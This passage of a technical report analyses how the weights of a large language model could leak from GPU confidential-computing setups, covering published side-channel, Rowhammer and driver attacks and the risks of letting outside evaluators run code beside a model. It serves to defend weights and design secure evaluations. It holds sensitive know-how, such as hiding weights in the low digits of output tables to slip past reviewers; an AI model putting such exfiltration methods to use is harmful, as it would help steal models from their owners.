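Side channels can leak weights in principle, but researchers don't appear to have copied a large language model from a GPU this way, with confidential mode on or off. They have recovered keys, user prompts and the weights of very small networks. Keys are the main worry for a weight owner because they are small enough to leak quickly.

### How fast would a leak have to be?

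The 70 GB model is 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits. The table shows how long a steady, error-free leak would take to transmit the model or a 256-bit key.

| Leak rate | 256-bit key | 70 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 887 years |
| 100 bit/s | 2.6 seconds | 177 years |
| 100 kbit/s | 3 milliseconds | 65 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 0.3 milliseconds | 6.5 days |

A key is also easier to recover from an incomplete recording. A thief who is missing 40 bits can try all of the roughly one trillion possibilities on a computer.

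Many published leakage rates are for *covert channels*, in which a program on the victim's side deliberately sends data by alternating between busy and idle. An attacker without such a program can only observe, and usually learns much less per second.

### Where the observer stands

Confidential mode removes some side channels and does nothing about others, depending on where the observer is.

| Observer's position | What researchers obtained | Effect of NVIDIA's confidential mode | Shown with the mode on? |
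|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPU, watching timing and caches | Keys, prompts, and the structure and some weights of small networks | None; the CPU maker has to deal with it | Only on protected CPUs |
| Host CPU, watching encrypted memory | Substitute weights for small networks | Removes it for layers that run on the GPU | No |
| NVLink | Which program is running | Removes it on Hopper; unclear on a Blackwell server split between VMs | No |
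| PCIe and host memory | Length of answers, and whether the model refused | Probably reduces it | Only for the size of small transfers |
| Another program on the same GPU | Traces of a program's activity | Removes it between VMs, but not inside one | No |
| Near the hardware, with a probe or antenna | 288 weights of a tiny network | None | No |

### Stepping through the VM on the host CPU

The host decides when the confidential VM runs, and the two share the CPU's caches. In *single-stepping*, the host interrupts the VM after each instruction and looks for changes that reveal, for example, which memory the VM used. Researchers first did this to Intel's SGX and later to AMD's confidential VMs. *SEV-Step* (2023) reported that no countermeasure was known for AMD's VMs.

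Intel TDX includes a defence against single-stepping. In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) found a way around it, and also found that the host could count the instructions the VM ran even while the defence was active. The count helped them reconstruct keys for ECDSA, a common signature method, because the signing code took slightly longer for some one-time secret numbers than for others.

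According to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*, Intel improved its detection of single-stepping in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module but doesn't plan to stop the counting. The encryption libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL changed their signing code instead. Intel rated the stepping flaw 2.5 out of 10 and told the journalist Kovacs that it "represents very little risk in real world environments".

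*TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and Weissteiner, 2025) soon got past the improved detection and single-stepped TDX again to attack OpenSSL's ECDSA code. It also showed that the host could run `clflush`, an ordinary instruction for clearing data from the cache, on a guest's memory and tell from the timing whether the guest had used that memory recently. The timing revealed an AES key after 8,986 recorded encryptions, and the secret behind a one-time-password generator after a single recording.

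Rauscher and colleagues attacked a version of AES that looks up values in tables, at addresses that depend on the key. Server CPUs have AES instructions that need no tables, and most current software uses them, which reduces the risk to the weights file. A weight owner should check that the program that decrypts the model uses these instructions.

The signature attacks are more worrying because a VM's TLS key is often an ECDSA key, and stealing it would enable the relay attack.

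Single-stepping is far too slow to follow the weights themselves. *TDXploit* takes one step every 3.7 milliseconds. Even if the VM needed only one instruction to decrypt each 16-byte block, stepping through the decryption of 70 GB of weights would take 187 days.

Researchers have also used performance counters to learn which branches a program took inside AMD's confidential VMs. Intel turns the counters off when a TDX guest starts running, but *TELESCOPE* (2026) describes an attack that uses a sibling core's counters instead.

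### Reading prompts from the tokenizer

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) recovered users' prompts from a TDX guest by targeting the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens and looks up a number for each one. The tokenizer usually runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU, so the GPU's confidential mode doesn't cover it.

TDX lets the host block and unblock pages of the guest's memory for routine management. The researchers blocked all but one page, waited until the guest tried to use a blocked page, recorded which one, and unblocked only that page. They then used cache timing to narrow each access to 64 bytes. By following the tokenizer's lookups, they rebuilt prompts from a single recording. The rebuilt prompts were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3.

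The tests covered three generations of Intel server CPUs, but each guest had only one virtual CPU and the clock speed was fixed. A busy commercial server would probably be noisier.

This method works on prompts because the tokenizer reads different memory locations for different words. A matrix multiplication reads the weights in the same order whatever their values are, so the access pattern reveals almost nothing about those values.

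*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) targeted activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, because common versions use memory differently for different inputs. The attack recovered all the first-layer weights of a small network inside an SGX enclave, with an average error below 1 percent. It needed 20 queries per input for each weight.

In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) single-stepped neural networks running in SGX to infer their structure, such as the number and type of layers. Their inferences were correct 93.6 to 97.3 percent of the time, depending on the software library. Knowing a language model's structure would save a thief some guesswork, but most of the model's value is in its weights.

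Both attacks work only if the network runs on the CPU. When an H100 runs the layers, the host can't interrupt them one instruction at a time or see which protected GPU memory they use.

### HyperTheft and patterns in encrypted memory

The attack that comes closest to stealing a model from a confidential VM dates from 2024 and relies on AMD's deterministic memory encryption. A host that can read the encrypted memory can tell whether each write changed the value stored at an address, without learning what the value was.

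Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, turned this record of repeated values into working weights:

1. The attacker trains small networks on tasks of their own, such as telling two kinds of image apart, and records the pattern of repeats that each one produces. About 28 tasks were enough.
2. The attacker trains a *hyper-network*, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It learns to turn a recorded pattern into weights that perform the same task.
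3. The attacker records the victim's network running once and gives the pattern to the hyper-network, which generates a substitute.

The attacker doesn't have to query the victim model or know its structure. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way and report accuracies of 77 to 97 percent, compared with 90 to 98 percent for the victim models.

Most of these tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. With ten possible answers, one of the simpler substitutes scored 68 to 73 percent, and a vote among 21 of them scored 91 to 94 percent.

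HyperTheft generates weights that differ from the victim model's but do a similar job, though people often describe it as recovering the original weights. The victims were mostly small image classifiers. For the larger vision transformers, the attack generated only the attention layers. Yuan and colleagues had to simulate their most detailed recordings because the SEV-Step tool didn't yet work with the latest AMD firmware.

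The method seems unlikely to extend to the 70 GB model, because it builds a separate substitute for each possible answer. A language model has perhaps 128,000 possible answers at each step, one for every token in its vocabulary.

Confidential mode also removes most of the data HyperTheft observes. The repeated values come from calculations between the layers, whose results stay in protected GPU memory on an H100. CPU makers have also blocked software access to the encrypted data. Hornetz and colleagues explain that TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read a guest's memory. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor, though not from an interposer.

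### Traffic on the links

An observer can learn something from a link without reading the data on it. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied two kinds of leak from NVLink. The first came from contention. When two programs use the same link, each slows the other down, so a spy program can time its own transfers to tell when the other is busy. The second came from performance counters whose totals included other users' traffic.

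Two cooperating programs used contention to send data at 70.59 kbit/s with a 4.78 percent error rate. At that speed, sending the 70 GB model would take 92 days, or at least 127 days with enough redundancy to correct the errors.

Without a cooperating sender, the researchers learned much less. They could identify which of 18 programs was running, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of up to 97.78 percent. On Google Cloud, they also identified which 3D character a program in another VM was drawing, with a score above 88 percent. That attack relied on the counters, which the spy could access by installing an older driver in its own VM, even if the victim's driver was up to date. None of the attacks recovered weights.

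Zhang and colleagues used P100 and V100 GPUs, which have no confidential mode. On Hopper, the mode disables performance counters and leaves no NVLink connection for an outsider to share, because a confidential VM has either one GPU and no NVLink traffic or all eight GPUs. Blackwell is less certain because if an operator gave four GPUs each to two VMs, both might send traffic through the same switches, and encryption wouldn't hide how busy the switches were. There seem to be no published tests of this.

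*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that doesn't need NVLink. The experiment simulated two customers, each renting one GPU in the same server. One customer repeatedly timed its own reads from main memory. The reads slowed down when the other customer's GPU was writing to many different memory pages, because both GPUs depended on the same memory controller.

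The researchers could use the length of these slowdowns to rank a language model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). If the model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, they could also detect refusals with up to 95.5 percent balanced accuracy. The full attack worked on about two thirds of new runs. Two cooperating programs could send only 20 bit/s, which is fast enough to leak a key but far too slow to leak a model's weights.

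Song and colleagues don't mention confidential mode in their set-up. The signal depends on how many different pages the victim uses, so confidential mode would probably weaken it if the driver keeps reusing a small bounce buffer. The attack also needs steady traffic from the GPU to main memory. The victims they tested kept part of their work in CPU memory, whereas the 70 GB model fits on its GPU and sends little back to main memory. A serving system with short bursts of traffic didn't leak measurably.

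Gu and colleagues obtained the only link timing result with confidential mode on, distinguishing large control transfers from small ones. They also note that earlier researchers reconstructed models by recording unencrypted traffic on the memory and PCIe buses, which is much harder now that both are encrypted.

### Another program on the same GPU

GPU caches can leak information the same way CPU caches do. An attacker fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times reads of that data to see which parts the victim pushed out. The same method works on the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations.

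Such attacks normally require the spy and the victim to share a GPU, and Gu and colleagues say this is also true of recent attacks on the partitions of a divided GPU. Each confidential VM has a whole GPU, so another customer can't run a spy program on that GPU. This doesn't stop a spy program that is already inside the VM, and Gu and colleagues warn that these attacks become critical if someone breaks into it.

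### Probes and antennas near the chip

A chip's power use and radio emissions change slightly with the numbers it processes. Confidential mode can't prevent this, because the GPU has to multiply by the real weights.

To find a weight, the attacker records the chip's power use while it processes many known inputs. They then predict how power use would vary across those inputs for each possible value of the weight, and choose the value whose prediction best fits the recordings.

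In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The attack took about 100,000 recordings on average, compared with millions for an earlier one. They made it easier by setting most of the inputs to zero, so that only one weight at a time affected the result.

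They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a gaming card, while it ran a language model with about one billion weights. They detected signals that depended on the weights, and still picked up leakage from a metre away through glass. But detecting this dependence is much easier than working out the weights themselves.

Horvath and colleagues suggest that a thief might need only a small part of a model. Developers often adapt a published model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, so only those weights are secret. The researchers estimate that finding one of them would take at most 2⁴⁴ guesses, which they consider practical for a well-equipped attacker. But a LoRA version of a 70-billion-weight model can easily have 100 million extra weights, and finding them all at that rate would take about 10²¹ guesses.

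Three of the same researchers worked on a later study with a more discouraging result for thieves. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated power attacks on complete, trained networks. They began with perfect measurements, which no real attacker has:

- An AES key took fewer than ten recordings.
- A usable copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000.
- A usable copy of an 11-layer network took 20,000.
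- For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and the calculations cost more than $5,000.

They then added as much noise as in an earlier experiment on real hardware. With 12.24 million recordings, they got 33.9 percent of the first layer's weights exactly right but only 1.74 percent of the second layer's.

Weights are hard to recover partly because a network adds up many products, and several candidate weights can give the same total once the chip rounds it. The data also varies less in deeper layers, so the attacker has less to compare. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data thoroughly, which helps the attacker tell a right guess from a wrong one.

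A thief doesn't need every weight to be exact. Qaiss and colleagues found that approximate copies often worked as well as the originals. Yuan and colleagues warn that a few wrong weights can ruin a network, but the studies they cite for this deliberately chose the most damaging errors.

The 70 GB model is much deeper than any of these networks, and an H100 has 132 blocks of compute cores working at once, compared with eight on the Jetson. Both differences would make the attack harder. But the model uses one byte per weight, and if those bytes are whole numbers, the rounding problem mostly goes away, which might make the attack easier. Qaiss and colleagues left whole-number models for future work.

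### Should the guarantee cover side channels?

Chip makers have good reasons not to promise protection against side channels. Removing cache leaks completely would mean redesigning hardware that is cheap largely because programs share it. Partial defences also have drawbacks. Song and colleagues could almost eliminate the leak they studied by putting customers on separate memory controllers, but a cloud company would then have less freedom in how it fills its servers.

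No complete defence against side channels exists, so a company that guaranteed there were none would probably have to withdraw the guarantee. Intel built protection against single-stepping into TDX and repaired it after TDXdown, but researchers got around it again the next year.

The exclusion of side channels weakens protection for weights less than it might seem, because giving each VM its own GPU removes the easiest attacks and the model's size makes the remaining ones slow.

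The case against excluding these attacks is that they come from the party the product is meant to stop. Intel responded to *TDXDown* (2024) by saying that the flaws it describes mainly help someone with full control of the hypervisor exploit weaknesses already present in encryption software. That is fair, but customers buy TDX because the hypervisor might be hostile.

Hornetz and colleagues object that excluding side channels leaves application developers to deal with leaks without good tools for finding them. Developers can still address leaks they know about. For example, Hornetz's team built a tokenizer that uses memory in the same way for every prompt, with an acceptable slowdown.

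Intel says that side channels are outside TDX's threat model, but NVIDIA's white papers don't list timing and cache leaks among either the attacks they cover or the attacks they exclude. It is reasonable for NVIDIA to leave these leaks out of its guarantee, but it should say so. A developer who reads that the host can't see code or data has little reason to check whether the VM's signing library is up to date, and an old one could leak the key to the weights.

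## Are weights safe from an outside researcher's code in the same confidential VM?

If a developer lets an outside researcher's code run in the confidential VM, that code can read the weights there without a side channel. Developers have reason to allow this because government safety institutes and independent evaluators want to examine models more closely than a public chat service permits, and developers don't want to send them the weights. In a confidential VM, the researcher's code can run against the weights while only the results leave.

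By default, the weights aren't safe from the researcher's code. NVIDIA and the CPU makers designed confidential computing to keep the host out of the VM, and it doesn't isolate programs inside the VM from each other.

Suppose a developer loads the 70 GB model onto an H100 and gives a visiting researcher access to the same VM. Evaluation scripts often load the model as a Python object, and the PyTorch library can save all of its weights to a file with one line of code. If the model runs in a separate program, a researcher with administrator rights can still read that program's memory or have the driver copy the weights back from the GPU.

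Attestation wouldn't reveal this. The CPU's report covers the software the VM started with. If that software includes a notebook where the researcher types commands, the report looks the same whatever they type.

### Separating the researcher's code from the model

The simplest way to isolate the researcher's code is to run it in a container under an ordinary user account. Linux then blocks that code from reading the model server's files or memory. But the code and the model server share one Linux kernel, and a flaw in the kernel could give the researcher administrator access.

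A container that can use the GPU can also reach NVIDIA's driver. Lin, Yan and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* (2026) that the driver sets up each program's GPU memory and stops programs from accessing each other's data. A flaw in the driver could therefore expose the weights even if Linux itself has no flaw.

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, its Confidential Containers product uses Kata Containers, software that gives a group of containers its own VM. The product's name can mislead, because the VM protects the group from the host, but containers in the same group still share a kernel.

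AMD and Intel processors can also divide a confidential VM internally. AMD's SEV-SNP has four privilege levels (VMPLs), and software at the top level controls which memory pages the lower levels can read. Intel's TD partitioning lets a small hypervisor inside the VM run up to three nested VMs. A developer could put the model server and GPU driver in the more privileged part and the researcher's Linux in the less privileged part. Even as an administrator of that Linux, the researcher could not then read the weights in CPU memory.

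These levels don't divide the GPU, though. Whichever part of the VM runs the driver controls the whole GPU, so the researcher's part must have no direct access to it. The developer would probably have to build much of this arrangement, because NVIDIA's August 2025 notes list ordinary Ubuntu as the guest operating system and don't describe such a split.

A narrow interface limits the researcher to a fixed set of requests, such as "answer this prompt" or "return the activations of layer 40", and the model server never runs the researcher's own code. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind. According to its abstract, the underlying confidential computing is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

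The choice of requests matters a lot. Some researchers want gradients, which measure how much an output would change if another number changed slightly. The model's last layer calculates each token's score by multiplying the incoming activations by that token's row of weights. The gradient of the score with respect to those activations is therefore the row itself:

*score* = *w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … , so ∂*score*/∂*a₁* = *w₁*

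In a typical 70-billion-weight model, one such request would return 8,192 weights, and 128,000 requests would return the whole last layer. A gradient with respect to the original prompt is safer because it mixes the weights of every layer. Requests for ordinary activations are also somewhat risky, because a researcher who gets a layer's inputs and outputs has the same data as someone intercepting traffic on an unencrypted NVLink connection.

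Separate VMs provide the strongest isolation. The model server runs in one confidential VM with its own GPU, the researcher's code runs in another, and the two communicate only through the narrow interface. An administrator of the researcher's VM has no special rights in the developer's VM. The researcher's VM may not need a GPU if it only sends prompts and scores answers.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether two such VMs can share a server. According to the August 2025 notes, NVIDIA added support for several confidential VMs on one machine, each with one GPU. But NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for Confidential Containers says that all GPUs on a host must go to one VM, even in single-GPU mode. The release notes for the same product apply that rule only to multi-GPU mode. Using two servers avoids the problem. The 140 GB model on Hopper would require two servers anyway if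 the researcher also needed a GPU, because the model's VM takes all eight GPUs on its server.

### Can two VMs share one GPU?

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one NVIDIA GPU into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and compute cores. NVIDIA's product page advertises it on Hopper and Blackwell as "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". That would let a developer and a researcher share a GPU, with hardware isolating their instances from each other.

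MIG doesn't appear to work in confidential mode. A customer who tried to turn it on got an error, and a reply in the undated forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing* said the combination "is not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, someone who hadn't tried the combination suggested that the hardware might support it. NVIDIA's 2026 support list for Confidential Containers includes only whole GPUs. A weight owner should assume MIG is unavailable in confidential mode until NVIDIA lists it as supported for a specific driver.

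MIG wouldn't help with the 70 GB model on an H100 in any case, because the largest partition smaller than the whole GPU has 40 GB of memory. Half a B200 would be big enough.

| Separation | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged container | Reading the model server's files and memory | Flaws in the shared kernel and GPU driver |
| Privilege levels inside the VM | An administrator in the researcher's part reading the developer's CPU memory | The GPU stays undivided, and the developer has to build the split |
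| Narrow interface | Running code in the model's process | Flaws in the server, and answers that reveal weights |
| Separate VMs, each with its own GPU if needed | Attacks through a shared kernel, driver or GPU | The interface between the VMs, and the cost of more hardware |
| MIG | Direct access to the other part's GPU memory | Apparently unavailable in confidential mode |

### Rowhammer on a shared GPU

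Programs that share a GPU also share its memory chips, and a weakness in those chips can defeat the separation between them even if the driver has no bugs. The chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data without permission to access it.

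*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) traces how quickly these attacks have improved. In 2025, GPUHammer produced the first such bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card. It damaged a model's weights enough to make the model less accurate, which harms the weights' integrity but doesn't reveal them.

GPUBreach turned the same effect into theft. A GPU stores its page tables, the maps from programs' addresses to physical memory, in its own memory. The attack has three steps:

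1. The attacker's program frees memory at the right moment, so that the driver puts one of the program's page tables next to rows the program can hammer.
2. It flips a bit in that table, which makes one entry point to a different place in memory.
3. It gets the driver to put another of its page tables in that place. The program can now edit its own page table and give itself access to any part of GPU memory.

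Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to read weights from a running language-model server. They also recovered a secret key from another program in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds each time.

The GPUBreach experiments ran with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair flipped bits, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on as a defence. On these cards, ECC can repair one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but it mistakes three flipped bits for one.

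GPUThor, published in August 2026, defeated ECC by producing far more bit flips than GPUHammer. Memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program is hammering and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also read decoy rows to hide the hammered ones. Earlier GPU attacks read the decoys as often as the hammered rows. GPUThor reads the hammered rows more often than the decoys, and produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

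With ECC on, four sections of the A6000's memory produced 94 double flips that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it failed to detect. The attacker could still use the double flips because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after detecting one. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the attack then gained control of memory in under two minutes.

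These results come from four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUThor found no bit flips on the seven other kinds of GPU it tested, including an A30, a server GPU with HBM2. It didn't test the H100 or B200, which use newer kinds of HBM. So nobody has shown that a researcher could steal weights this way from the GPUs that developers normally use for large models.

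The H100 may still be vulnerable. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Newer HBM has extra error correction inside the chip, but researchers have produced harmful bit flips in DDR5 memory with a similar feature.

Confidential mode offers no obvious defence against Rowhammer, which disturbs the memory cells and doesn't need to get past the firewall. The GPUBreach paper lists the mode's effect as unknown. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition may be an exception because it encrypts its external memory. A flipped bit would probably scramble a whole block when the GPU decrypted it, so the attacker couldn't choose the new address.

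OSG (2026), an advisory for a US research computing network, reports that NVIDIA updated its guidance after GPUThor and that the attack has no CVE number. A developer can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, but the GPUThor team found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. It's simpler not to give the researcher's code access to the model's GPU.

### From the GPU to the guest kernel

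GPUBreach also let an ordinary program gain administrator access to the whole machine, because NVIDIA's driver didn't check the stated length of messages from the GPU's GSP. The driver copies these messages into a buffer with room for 16 slots. An attacker who set the length to 17 slots could overwrite memory next to the buffer and then change data in the Linux kernel. Inside a confidential VM, administrator access would give the researcher everything in the VM, including any file key left there.

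The host might be able to exploit the same mistake without Rowhammer, because it can already write to the GSP's message queue, including the unencrypted length field. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver copies each message to private memory before checking it for tampering. A false length might therefore corrupt the VM's kernel before the check.

Neither team reports trying this, and the code for confidential mode may contain a check that neither mentions. But the GPUBreach team confirmed the driver flaw in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, so a weight owner should ask NVIDIA which version fixed it.

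### How much can leave?

A researcher who can read the weights still has to get them out of the VM. Sending out the 70 GB model would take 70 days at 1 GB a day, or about 190 years at 1 MB a day. A thief could halve these times by compressing the model to four bits per weight, which usually makes it only slightly worse.

Such a limit works only if data can't leave the VM any other way. The researcher's code must therefore have no network connection of its own and no administrator rights, because an administrator could put the weights in shared memory for the host to read. That would be a serious risk if the researcher worked for the server operator. The 32-byte file key is small enough to leak under any daily limit, so the VM should erase it before the researcher's code starts.

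The right limit depends on the research. The table gives approximate sizes for a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, at two bytes per number.

| Output | Size | How many add up to 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marks for 10,000 questions | 1.25 kB | 56 million |
| A *probe*, a simple detector for one concept in one layer | 16 kB | 4.3 million |
| One set of activations per layer for one token | 1.3 MB | 53,000 |
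| Text of 10,000 answers, 500 words each | 30 MB | 2,300 |
| The same activations for a 1,000-token prompt | 1.3 GB | 53 |
| A dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer | 2.1 GB | 33 |

A question-and-answer test fits easily under a limit of 1 MB a day if the researcher exports only the scores. Research on internal activations doesn't fit, because the activations from a single long prompt exceed even 1 GB. The dictionary in the last row is a trained list of patterns that researchers commonly use to interpret a layer's activations.

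Researchers could analyse the activations inside the protected machine and take out only a small result, such as a probe, but more of their code would then have to run near the model. Limiting what leaves the machine therefore often means letting in more outside code. If the developer accepts only fixed requests instead, more data has to leave. Analysing the activations in a separate confidential VM avoids much of this conflict, because the developer can send them there in bulk and let only small results out.

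### Reviewing output and code

The developer can inspect each result before it leaves, but a reviewer may not notice hidden weights. If a table contains a million measurements with eight digits each, a malicious program could replace the last few digits of each with pieces of the weights, and the table would still look normal. A reviewer would have to read five million words to check the 10,000 answers in the table above, and their wording could also hide data.

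Fixed output formats limit leaks more reliably than a reviewer's judgement. If the exit program accepts only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, each score can carry less than seven bits of information, whatever the researcher's code does. Rounding measurements and releasing only averages also restrict how much information can leave. These limits suit a test agreed in advance better than open-ended research, where nobody yet knows which details matter.

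The developer can also review the code before it runs. Once both sides approve a version, they include its hash in the measurements that attestation checks, and the key-release service releases the key only for that version. This proves that the approved code ran, but the reviewers can still have missed something harmful in it, such as a line in one of the many outside packages that Python programs use. Loading some data files, including those in Python's common "pickle" format, can also run code, so the reviewers have to check the data as well.

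The evaluator may also have secrets, such as test questions that the developer could train the model to answer well if it saw them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods do particularly little to protect evaluators' privacy. Code review can reveal how a test works, and output review can reveal the questions through the answers. If the developer isn't allowed to see the code or the output, an automatic exit program that both sides have approved has to enforce the limits on what leaves the VM.

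### Trials of model evaluation in protected machines

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with private data, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial's setup, a confidential VM on Microsoft Azure with AMD SEV-SNP and one H100. The trial used the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret weights and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

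The researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides then approved and signed all the code before the real files entered the VM. The account describes nothing that isolated the test code from the model, so the weights' safety depended on that review. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would usually want to hide.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, and all but 71 seconds were spent preparing and approving the test. That is quick for a test that runs once, but a researcher studying a model's internals might change their code 30 times a day, which would require more than 13 hours of preparation and approval at the same pace.

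*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 inside protected environments. Llama's weights were already public, so this trial didn't put a secret model at risk either.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried giving an evaluator deeper access in 2026. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The trial used their company Tinfoil's platform to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200s. The evaluator used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) that copies out activations as each layer runs. Pour Demain's design also allows a few other kinds of measurement and controls what leaves.

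The tool attaches small pieces of Python to the model server. The weights are safe from this code only if the developer chooses it, because a researcher who could supply their own code would be running it in the model's process.

Confidential mode made GLM-5.1 33 percent slower with the tool attached and 7 percent slower in ordinary use. The tool prevents the server from replaying recorded GPU commands, so the CPU must send far more commands over the encrypted link. But the tool causes most of the total delay even without encryption. In a fuller set of timings, apparently from another model, a run took 0.45 seconds normally, 1.57 seconds with the tool, and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and confidential mode.

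Google DeepMind ran the first trials with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for running approved software in a confidential VM. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation organisation AVERI tested it first, using unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined's software managed how the code was submitted, approved and run on protected GPUs. Neither announcement names the GPU model or describes isolation between programs inside the VM.

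OpenMined says the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. The hardware mainly protected the prompts, because Google owned the weights and ran the cloud. The evaluators never controlled the host, so the approved code and the limits on what it could return kept the weights from them. A developer who rented another company's servers for the same test would also need the hardware to protect the weights.

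The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has also announced joint research with OpenMined on testing models while the model, the data or the questions stay secret (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

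## How can weights still leak when the hardware works as designed?

Confidential mode protects the weights from the moment the VM decrypts them until the VM shuts down. The developer has unencrypted copies long before that, and the VM's own software can leak the weights even when the hardware works correctly. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference design for running private models on a customer's servers, lists several threats that the design doesn't stop, including a malicious guest image, vulnerable inference code and a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

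### Unencrypted copies at the developer

Training produces unencrypted weights, which staff then copy for testing, fine-tuning and backups. A thief who finds one of these copies doesn't need to attack a GPU. The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes two remedies. The developer can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted file exists, or it can train inside a protected machine so that even its own staff never have an unencrypted copy. The second option is hard for the largest models because GPUs in confidential mode can't yet send data directly to GPUs in other servers.

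Weights can be stolen from copies outside the protected VM. A model has usually spent months on a training cluster, and a thief with an engineer's password would look there first. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if weights can be decrypted only inside the protected boundary, stealing them requires breaking the same protections that secure users' queries. That is too optimistic unless the developer has secured or deleted the earlier copies of the weights, a problem that queries may not have because they can exist only on the user's device and in the VM.

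OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar point about the company's own research machines, which need the weights for training and which attackers can reach with stolen credentials. *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's defences. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, researchers get access for a limited time, and several people must approve infrastructure changes. These measures would work equally well on GPUs without a confidential mode.

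### Who can change the key manager's rules?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key manager, the service that releases the file key:

- **The cloud company's key service.** This is the most convenient option. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, edit the access rule to include themselves, and decrypt the file. The cloud company could do the same.
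- **The developer's own machine.** This keeps the key away from the cloud company, but the developer has to write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong.
- **A confidential VM.** The key never leaves protected memory, but some confidential VMs have nowhere safe to store it between restarts.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, effectively requires the third option for models whose theft would be most dangerous. It also calls for protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD don't promise.

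In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer uploads its keys to a key manager on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* adds that the developer controls the release rule. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the developer hosts the key manager and only software rules protect it, the host can technically decrypt the weights. In the hospital example, the hospital would have both the encrypted file and the computer that holds the file's key. The developer would do better to keep the key manager on its own site.

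Requiring several people to approve changes protects against one dishonest or careless administrator. The developer can also split a backup of the key between them with Shamir's secret sharing, which OpenAI mentions as a method for protecting keys that can stay offline. To split a key *k* so that any two people can recover it, the developer picks a random number *a* and a large prime *p*, and gives person number *x* the value

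*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax* mod *p*

Persons 1 and 2 can together calculate *k* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) mod *p*, but either value alone fits every possible key.

It is more practical to require two people to approve changes to the rule for releasing the key, and let the key manager apply that rule automatically, than to require two approvals for every release. A VM needs the key each time it starts, so approving every release would be slow. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key manager offline except when a server has to load the weights.

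### A release rule that gives the model away

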